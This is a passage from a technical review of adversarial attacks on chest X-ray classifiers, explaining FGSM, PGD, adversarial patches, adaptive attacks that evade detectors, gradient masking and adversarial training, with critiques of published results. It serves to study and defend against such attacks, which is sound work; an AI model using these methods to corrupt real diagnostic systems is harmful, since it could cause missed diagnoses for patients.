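# White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Classifiers and the Limits of Adversarial Training

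## How chest X-ray classifiers are trained, attacked and defended

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a radiograph and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make the network get it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), and can use them to calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to classify them correctly.

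The attacks come from general image recognition. Building on a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single quick calculation could make many kinds of network misclassify their inputs. Chest radiographs became a test case after 2017, when hospitals began to release them by the hundred thousand. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a network with four radiologists on 420 images. The network scored 0.435 on pneumonia and the radiologists averaged 0.387, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Both scores are low because pneumonia is hard to tell from other shadows on the lung and the radiologists often disagreed with one another.

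### From radiograph to probabilities

CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, and much of the later work uses the same design. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and textures. Later layers apply their filters to the earlier maps and so respond to larger shapes, such as the outline of the heart. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the maps of all earlier layers in that block. These connections, together with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values), make such a deep network trainable.

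Between blocks the network shrinks its maps. An image of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as 1,024 maps of 7 × 7 numbers, and the network averages each map into one number. For every finding, a last layer then takes a weighted sum of those 1,024 averages. That sum is the logit, z, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.50 and a logit of 1.39 to 0.80. Each finding has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to one. This makes the network a multi-label classifier, which can detect both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs in the same patient.

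Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. Rajpurkar and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, summed over the 14 findings:

L = − Σ ( y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) )

Here y is 1 if the label lists the finding and 0 if it does not. If a finding is present, the loss is 0.22 when the classifier gives it a probability of 0.80 and 1.02 when the probability is 0.36. After each small batch of images, backpropagation computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program then adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

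When a finding is rare, a network can keep its loss low by always predicting that the finding is absent. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) countered this by giving positive cases more weight in the loss. Their AUC for pneumonia, which was present in fewer than 1% of the images, rose from 0.52 to 0.63 (0.5 is chance).

An attacker can reuse the same computations that train the classifier. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

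### Four public datasets and their labels

Four collections supply most of the images in this field. Wang and colleagues built ChestX-ray8 from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health and then extended it to 14 findings as ChestX-ray14. Three more collections followed in 2019. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one from Stanford, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes one from Boston, and *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes one from Spain.

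| Dataset | Images | Source | Who or what assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Text-mining software |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, California | Rule-based software; radiologists for the small validation and test sets |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Two rule-based programs |
| PadChest | 160,868 | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | Physicians for 27% of the reports, a neural network for the rest |

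Having radiologists relabel hundreds of thousands of images was too expensive, so software extracted the labels from the written reports. The CheXpert program, developed by Irvin and colleagues, searches a report for mentions of a finding, classifies each mention as affirming the finding, denying it or leaving it uncertain, and then combines the mentions into one label. Small errors in the rules can produce wrong labels. For example, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt, but a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would record pneumothorax as absent. CheXpert therefore checks for certain phrases of doubt before it checks for denials.

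Radiology reports often express uncertainty. In CheXpert's training set, the label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) is "uncertain" for 12.8% of studies and positive for only 6.8%. How developers treat uncertain labels affects a classifier's performance. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the network's AUC was 0.858 when Irvin and colleagues counted the uncertain cases as positive and 0.811 when they counted them as negative.

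The labels match the radiology reports much better than they match the images. Wang and colleagues had two annotators mark up 900 reports by hand, and their software reached 94% precision and recall against those annotations. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and accepted a label if the finding could plausibly be there. Even by that lenient rule, the label was right for only 60% of the images labelled pneumonia, 70% of those labelled with an enlarged heart and 14% of those labelled emphysema. Most of the "emphysema" images showed subcutaneous emphysema, or air under the skin, which is a different condition. Part of the problem is that radiologists write for colleagues who know the patient, so they can write "no change" and leave out everything the image shows.

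Pneumothorax did well in that check, at 90%, but 80% of the positive images contained a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among images without a drain, the figure fell to 60%. A network trained on this dataset can score well by detecting chest drains rather than collapsed lungs.

The problem extends beyond the oldest dataset. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to judge 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels overall, and with fewer than 40% of CheXpert's labels for pneumonia and pneumothorax. In about a fifth of cases, one radiologist accepted a label that the other rejected, so ordinary disagreement between readers explains some of the shortfall. The sample was also small,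 with 20 images per finding.

These errors affect robust accuracy, the share of cases a model still gets right under attack, because an answer counts as right when it matches the label. If four in ten pneumonia labels are wrong, some of the attacks counted as successful will have moved the model from a wrong answer to a correct one. Counting how often an attack changes the model's answer avoids this problem, but it does not show whether the original answer was correct.

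### AUC, sensitivity and specificity

Most papers in this field report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. CheXNet's AUC ranged from 0.73 for infiltration to 0.94 for emphysema. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a hospital needs a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. This threshold, called the operating point, determines the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who trigger an alert) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients who do not).

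Even without an attack, a classifier with a respectable AUC can be useless at its chosen thresholds when the images come from another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained networks on one of four datasets, chose thresholds on that dataset, and applied both to the other three. One network, a ConvNeXt-B trained on ChestX-ray14, had an average AUC of 0.87 on PadChest. With the ChestX-ray14 thresholds, its sensitivity there was 1.000 and its specificity 0.001, so it flagged nearly every healthy image.

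### The one-step attack and why small changes add up

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest gradient attack. The attacker picks a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel may change, and moves every pixel by exactly that amount in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its label and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether that slope is positive or negative. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values, which are 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review).

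A linear model shows why such tiny changes can work. Suppose the model reads 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products to get a logit. An image with pneumonia gets a logit of 1.39, a probability of 0.80. The attacker may change each pixel by one grey level out of 255, which no one would notice. To lower the logit, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then contributes 0.01 × 1/255, all in the same direction:

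50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 1.97

The logit falls from 1.39 to −0.58, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the alert disappears.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the prediction. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one grey level, the contributions to the logit mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009, and the probability stays within a fraction of a percentage point of 0.80. The attack moves the logit by 224 times that standard deviation, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n pixels and an average weight of size m, changing each pixel by ε can move the logit by ε × m × n. The damage therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each one stays the same. On a real radiograph, clipping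 weakens the attack slightly because a border that is already black cannot get darker.

An attack can cause missed diagnoses without changing the AUC. Suppose the attacker in the same example lowers every patient's logit by 1.97, whether the patient is healthy or diseased. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too, but every diseased patient whose probability was between 0.50 and 0.88 drops below the threshold. To lower the AUC, an attack has to push the scores of diseased patients down and those of healthy patients up.

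For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what this explanation requires. Small changes can still add up, but the slope at the original image becomes a poor guide a short distance away, so a single step can miss the worst change.

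### Many small steps

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking short steps and working out the slope again after each one:

x₍t+1₎ = Π( x₍t₎ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x₍t₎, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels from its original value, in steps of 1.5, and one pixel that started at 120 is now at 123. The attacker runs the current image through the network, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation to find the slope of the loss at every pixel. The slope at this pixel is positive, so the step raises it to 124.5, and the projection then brings it back to the limit of 124. A neighbouring pixel with a negative slope goes down by 1.5 in the same step, while a black pixel with a negative slope stays at 0. The attacker updates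 all 50,176 pixels at once, then computes new slopes from the new image.

The number of steps and the step size should be chosen together. Five steps of half a grey level can change a pixel by at most 2.5 levels, so a test that starts from the original image with those settings and a stated budget of 4 never uses the whole budget. Many versions of PGD start at a random point within the budget, in which case the steps should be able to cross the full allowed range.

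### Budgets and pixel scales

"ε = 0.01" has no meaning unless the pixel scale is given, because programs store pixels on different scales. It is about two and a half grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a hundredth of a grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. CheXNet subtracts the average brightness of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. After that conversion, 0.01 is a little over half a grey level.

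| Grey levels out of 255 | ε on a 0 to 1 scale | ε on a −1 to 1 scale | ε after ImageNet normalisation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 0.139 |

Readers can easily make this mistake with the best-known picture in the field. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's classification of a photograph with ε = 0.007. That would be nearly two grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale, but on the scale their network used it was one level, the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold.

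A perturbation budget from a paper does not carry over directly to a hospital's own image files, because public 8-bit radiographs are reduced copies of the originals. According to Oakden-Rayner, the originals behind ChestX-ray14 have about 3,000 to 4,000 grey levels and the public files have 255. If the conversion is even, one level in the public file covers roughly 12 to 16 levels in the hospital's. The conversion for MIMIC-CXR is uneven because Johnson and colleagues also equalised the histogram, which stretches contrast where many pixels have similar values. One grey level in those public files therefore stands for different amounts of X-ray signal across the brightness range.

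An attack with a very small perturbation budget may not survive being saved to an image file. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested budgets as small as 0.5/255. An 8-bit file cannot store half a grey level, so rounding either removes a change of that size or doubles it. Results at that budget therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded pixel values directly to the model.

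### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The usual formulation, which goes back to a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, has two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average over the training images of ( the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε )

Here δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it for every batch with a few steps of PGD against the current weights. Ten steps add ten forward and backward passes per batch, so training takes around eleven times as much computation.

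Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an earlier form of adversarial training on handwritten digits that took less computation, giving equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected, since the effects of random changes to pixels tend to cancel out. But they tested the network with the same one-step attack used in training, so the 17.9% doesn't indicate how it would have performed against a stronger attack.

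TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates two aims that plain adversarial training mixes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, write its loss as

L = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by β, which measures how far the prediction on the attacked image differs from the prediction on the clean one. Mouton and colleagues used β = 5, a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. In the linear example, where the attack reduced a probability from 0.80 to 0.36, the clean term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.41. With β = 5, the second term is 2.04, about nine times the first, so training would mostly push the two predictions to agree.

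The second term compares the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images, so it needs no label. In Zhang's original version, the attack needs no label either, because it maximizes the difference between the same two predictions. This could help with chest X-rays, where many labels are wrong. However, a network that gives nearly the same answer for every image also makes the second term close to zero. Only the first term discourages this, so the developer has to find a value of β that keeps clean performance good enough to be useful.

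### What a trustworthy white-box test needs

An attack proves that a model is vulnerable at a given perturbation budget if it succeeds, but proves very little if it fails, since a better attack might have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and a test is more informative when more effort goes into the attack.

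The tester raises the number of PGD steps until robust accuracy stops falling, then restarts the attack from several random points. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding an existing weakness, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

Repeating the attack step doesn't help if the gradients are uninformative. A model can look robust because its gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions, even though harmful changes to the image still exist and can be found another way. Researchers call this gradient masking. Multiplying the linear model's weights and constant term by 100, for example, leaves every case on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, with or without an attack, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the logit of the pneumonia image is now 139, and a computer rounds the resulting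 probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, which is now 1 − 1 = 0. FGSM and PGD take the sign of zero and leave the image unchanged, so the model appears perfectly robust in testing. An attacker who follows the gradient of the logit instead of the loss lowers the logit by 197, to −58, and the alert disappears as it did before.

Real systems mask gradients in less obvious ways. Rounding pixel values before they reach the network makes the slope zero almost everywhere. Random resizing makes it noisy. Certain results should make a tester suspicious:

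- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A transfer attack, computed on a different model, beats the white-box attack.
- Some accuracy remains at an enormous budget. With ε = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale an attacker can turn every radiograph into the same flat grey, and no model can diagnose that.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a standard set of four strong attacks that needs no hand tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. A third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack to check their adversarially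 trained networks at 4/255. The standard version is designed for models that pick one class out of several, and one of its losses compares the three highest scores. Testers of a two-class pneumonia model or a multi-label classifier therefore have to adapt it and should report how they did so.

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses in a defence it was not built for, so a defended system should also be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed against the whole system. If the system rounds its pixels, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the prediction but treats it as a smooth function when computing the slope. If it resizes images at random, the attacker averages the slope over many random draws. If a detector screens out suspicious images, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and looks for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector.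 There is no standard recipe for adaptive attacks, and the outcome depends on how hard the tester tried, which is awkward when the tester also invented the defence.

Early work on chest X-rays mostly fell short of this standard. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but ran them for very few steps and with limited budgets. Only two papers tested a strong defence, and five others relied on defences that were weak or already broken. Even a brief attack usually succeeds against an undefended model, so using few steps is a bigger problem when a paper claims that a defence works.

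## The first attacks on ChestX-ray14 models

Five months after CheXNet, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reported attacks on three medical classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease, one for skin cancer and one for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The researchers wanted to warn that people with a financial motive could manipulate such systems, so they used the same kind of network as the best-known medical papers.

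Their pneumothorax model was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections around each block of layers. They fine-tuned it from ImageNet weights to distinguish ChestX-ray14 images labelled pneumothorax from those labelled "no finding". The test set contained about 15% of the patients, none of whom appeared in the training set.

The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1. For the transfer attack, Finlayson and colleagues computed the changes on a separately trained ResNet-50. They also made adversarial patches. Each is a small, clearly visible image, computed once, that changes the diagnosis when placed anywhere on any radiograph. As a control, they used a patch that was not computed to fool the network.

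| Chest X-ray input | Accuracy | AUC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| PGD, transferred | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
| Ordinary patch | 92.1% | 0.539 | 95.8% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.0% | 0.000 | 98.8% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 9.7% | 0.004 | 83.3% |

The white-box AUC of 0.000 follows from the accuracy of 0%, since every pneumothorax image scores below 0.5 and every healthy image scores above it. To get that result, the attacker must know the correct label of each image.

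The ordinary patch brought the AUC down from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance, but barely changed the accuracy because pneumothorax is rare in this dataset. ChestX-ray14 has 60,412 images labelled "no finding" and 5,298 labelled pneumothorax, so a model that always answers "no pneumothorax" would be right roughly 92% of the time. The network was about as accurate as that with the ordinary patch in place, and only about three points more accurate on clean images. Its AUC on clean images is therefore much better evidence that it had learned to recognise pneumothorax. The control also shows that some of the harm from an adversarial patch comes from having an unfamiliar object in the picture. The computed pattern accounts for the rest of the fall in AUC, from 0.539 to 0.000.

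The transfer result applies to an attacker who can train a close copy of the target. Both networks had the same design and started from ImageNet weights, which makes it more likely that a change computed on one will work on the other.

The notes to *adversarial medicine*, the code released with the paper, report nearly identical results for Inception, a different network design. They also warn of "some big problems in these datasets" and say the models are good only for proofs of concept.

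### Ten attacks on two networks

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) tried a wider range of attacks on two larger networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. They merged the 14 findings into a single "disease" class and trained both networks from scratch on 95,128 images. They then attacked 200 test images, 93 with disease and 107 without.

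Accuracy on clean images was only 0.70 to 0.73, when always answering "no disease" would have scored 0.535. Even those figures may overstate how well the networks would do on new patients, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose the test images at random from a dataset with between three and four images per patient on average. The networks had therefore probably been trained on other images of many of the test patients.

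Five of the ten attacks used gradients: FGSM, PGD, the Basic Iterative Method (a close relative of PGD), DeepFool and L-BFGS. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary, while L-BFGS uses a general-purpose optimiser to find a small change to the image. Two more attacks used only the network's scores. One was local search, which finds and changes the most sensitive pixels, and the other changes a single pixel. The last three used only the network's final answer, and blurred the image, reduced its contrast or added random noise until that answer changed.

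Each network had two versions, one with max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small window, and one with average pooling, which keeps the mean. The table shows the accuracy after each white-box attack.

| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2, max | NASNet-Large, max | Inception-ResNet-v2, average | NASNet-Large, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
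| Five gradient attacks | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Local search | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Single pixel | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The zeros look like Finlayson and colleagues' result, but they come from a different kind of test. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran their attacks with *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library that has no fixed budget by default. Its version of FGSM, for example, tries larger and larger steps until the label flips, and returns the smallest step that works. Rauber and colleagues treat the size of that change as the measure of robustness:

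R = the average over the test images of ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x

Accuracy is the wrong number to report from such a search, as the linear model from the previous section shows. Its pneumonia image had a logit of 1.39, and a change of one grey level per pixel lowered the logit by 1.97. The search would stop at about 0.7 of a grey level, where the logit reaches zero. With every weight a tenth as large and the same starting logit, the search would need about seven grey levels. Both models would have an accuracy of 0.00, even though the second is ten times as robust.

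Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did not report the sizes of the changes, but they rated how easily a person could see each group of attacks, and the gradient attacks were the hardest to see. Their result therefore supports the claim that changes too subtle for a person to notice easily can flip these networks' answers. It can't show which network is more robust, or whether either would withstand changes limited to, say, one grey level.

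The same stopping rule explains why the wrong answers had low confidence. After successful attacks on the disease class, the networks gave the wrong answer with a probability of only about 0.50 to 0.55. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues interpreted higher values as a sign of a stronger attack or a more vulnerable network, but a search that stops as soon as the label flips will nearly always end close to 0.50. Finlayson and colleagues' attack kept raising the loss after the label had flipped, and the resulting wrong answers had an average confidence of 100%.

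Using the smallest change that fools a network also affects the transfer results. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues computed gradient attacks on one network and tested them on the other, accuracy was 43% to 59%, far above the 15.1% in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment. Different architectures probably explain some of the gap. But a change that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may not fool the other network if its boundary is slightly further away. And if the first network already misclassifies an image, the smallest change is no change, so the other network should receive that image unaltered. With clean accuracy near 70%, that would be about three in ten images. An attacker who changed every image by the maximum allowed amount would probably lower accuracy further.

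In one transferred attack, low-contrast images computed against NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 0.70 to 0.81. This may be because reducing contrast far enough turns every radiograph into the same flat grey, which a network always classifies the same way. Accuracy could rise if NASNet-Large classifies flat grey as "disease" and Inception-ResNet-v2 classifies it as "no disease". The attack would then mostly alter healthy images, and the changes would push Inception-ResNet-v2 towards the correct answer for them.

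Blur reduced accuracy to 0.06 or less on all four networks, although the paper's text calls the score-based and decision-based attacks "almost unsuccessful". That description does fit the single-pixel attack, which never worked. Most of the blurred, low-contrast and noisy images were easy to spot by eye, and a radiologist would probably notice them. The images still changed the networks' predictions, and a radiograph can be blurred simply because the patient moved.

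The evidence on pooling is also mixed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that average pooling made NASNet-Large 18% stronger. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 18 points higher with average pooling (0.48 against 0.30), but Inception-ResNet-v2's was 18 points lower (0.14 against 0.32). With 200 images, an accuracy near 0.5 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

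The basic finding has held up better than the details. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that later comparisons have consistently found chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable to FGSM, PGD and similar attacks, and that some of the vulnerability remains after adversarial training.

### Do more classes make a model easier to attack?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019; journal version 2021), Ma, Niu and colleagues tested fixed attack budgets between 0.2/255 and 5/255 and measured how accuracy fell as the budget grew. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell pneumothorax from "no finding", then trained a three-class version that added masses and a four-class version that also added nodules. Each model had to choose exactly one class, unlike a multi-label classifier.

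At 1/255, PGD and two other iterative attacks reduced all three models to 0.00% accuracy, and FGSM left between 0.74% and 2.14%. The models differ more clearly at 0.3/255:

| Accuracy (%) at 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| FGSM | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
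| Carlini–Wagner | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

Attacks succeeded more often on models with more classes, with two small exceptions. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, was least successful on the three-class model. Under FGSM at 1/255, the three-class model also kept slightly more accuracy than the two-class model.

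The lower clean accuracy of the models with more classes doesn't explain the trend. Relative to clean accuracy, FGSM cut accuracy by 83% for the two-class model, 89% for the three-class model and 96% for the four-class model. PGD cut it by more than 99% for all three, which left almost no room for a difference between them.

The cause may be the similarity of the classes rather than their number. Radiologists separate nodules from masses mainly by size, with the line at 3 centimetres, so the four-class model had to make a much finer distinction than the two-class model. Adding an easily recognised class might have had less effect. However, Ma and colleagues note that studies of everyday photographs also find datasets with more classes harder to defend.

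Rounding to an 8-bit file would remove a change of 0.3 grey levels, so the results at 0.3/255 are useful mainly for comparing models. If Ma and colleagues set their budgets on the −1 to 1 scale they used for pixels, the changes were half that size.

The two-class model had a more basic problem. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.99%, but its AUC was only 0.61. ChestX-ray14 has about 2,200 images with pneumothorax as their only label, and Ma and colleagues' two-class dataset had 61,602 images. If the test set had the same mix, always answering "no finding" would have been right about 96% of the time. Finlayson and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.937 on a very similar task, so the low AUC may partly reflect how it was calculated. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and is usually lower. Even if the AUC was calculated this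 way, the network would have missed about three quarters of the pneumothoraces before any attack. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from false alarms that the attack caused in healthy patients.

### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, and gave two reasons. The first was that rich biological texture may draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. They based this on saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change affects the loss most. On some medical images, the sensitive areas were much larger than on photographs. They accepted that texture is only a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

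Ma and colleagues put more weight on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was designed for the thousand-class ImageNet dataset, and they argue that it has far more capacity than a simple medical task needs. Halfway through the network, the feature maps for medical images looked much simpler than those for photographs. When they moved images along two attack directions, the loss also rose much more steeply for the medical images, so a small change to the image could greatly increase the model's error.

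This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because they never trained a smaller network on the same images. The comparison with photographs is also weak. Their figure for photographs, a budget above 8/255, comes from earlier work on targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. In their own attacks, they counted any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve when there are many classes.

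Ma and colleagues also found the attacks easy to detect. One detector measured how close an image's internal features were to those of ordinary training images of the same class. On chest X-rays, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.993 for FGSM and 1.000 for the three iterative attacks. Another method, based on distances to neighbouring images at every layer, reached only 0.784 for FGSM. Ma and colleagues think detection works because the attacks disturb large areas outside the diseased region, making the features unlike those of any normal image. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would also try to keep the features looking normal, and Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks confined to the diseased region might fool both the model and the detector.

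### Are smaller networks safer?

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and a plain five-layer convolutional network, on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The chest images came from a smaller collection of 5,863 radiographs labelled pneumonia or normal, not from ChestX-ray14. The researchers trained each network ten times on different random splits and attacked about 150 test images per class.

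Without adversarial training, all five networks had similar clean accuracy, but the smaller ones were more robust to attack. The five-layer network kept 88.37% accuracy on chest X-rays under PGD. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the perturbation budget for that test because it gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so the advantage it shows is a best case. They recommend that hospitals and developers without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

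The experiment doesn't fully support that advice, because the five-layer network has no shortcut connections and uses unusually large filters, so it differs from the ResNets in more than size. The comparison between ResNet-8 and ResNet-50 is cleaner, and the smaller network was also more robust there. This supports Ma and colleagues' explanation for undefended networks, at least on a fairly easy two-class task.

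The pattern is much less regular after adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, before and after a PGD attack. They presumably measured the attack budgets in grey levels out of 255, as they did for training.

| Images (test budget) | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (10) | 94.01 → 82.14 | 88.27 → 74.05 | 84.92 → 72.96 | 89.90 → 61.11 |
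| Skin photographs (1) | 88.14 → 82.37 | 89.56 → 74.49 | 88.02 → 80.01 | 89.64 → 74.92 |
| Retinal scans (4) | 78.12 → 47.28 | 71.01 → 62.56 | 62.77 → 57.06 | 88.67 → 67.95 |

On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 lost 12 points and ResNet-50 lost 29, but ResNet-32 also lost only 12, despite having four times as many layers as ResNet-8. The results on retinal scans contradicted the advice to use small networks, since ResNet-50 was the most accurate network under attack and ResNet-8 the least. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that, after adversarial training, the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust, and that size matters when clean accuracies are similar. Yet on chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack.

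The training attack was also fairly weak. For chest X-rays, it had a budget of 3/255 and took seven steps, each a tenth of that budget, so it could move a pixel at most 2.1 grey levels from its starting point. The test budget was more than three times as large. The study tested only FGSM and 20-step PGD, and stronger attacks might lower the four robust accuracies by different amounts and change their ranking.

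Research on skin images also suggests that smaller models are not necessarily safer. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, both designed to run efficiently on mobile devices, were among the hardest models to defend, and hybrid designs outperformed them by more than 25% under attack. To separate the effect of size from that of design, researchers would need to widen or narrow a single architecture, match the versions on clean performance, and test them all against the same strong attacks at several perturbation budgets.

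## Testing seven models on three datasets

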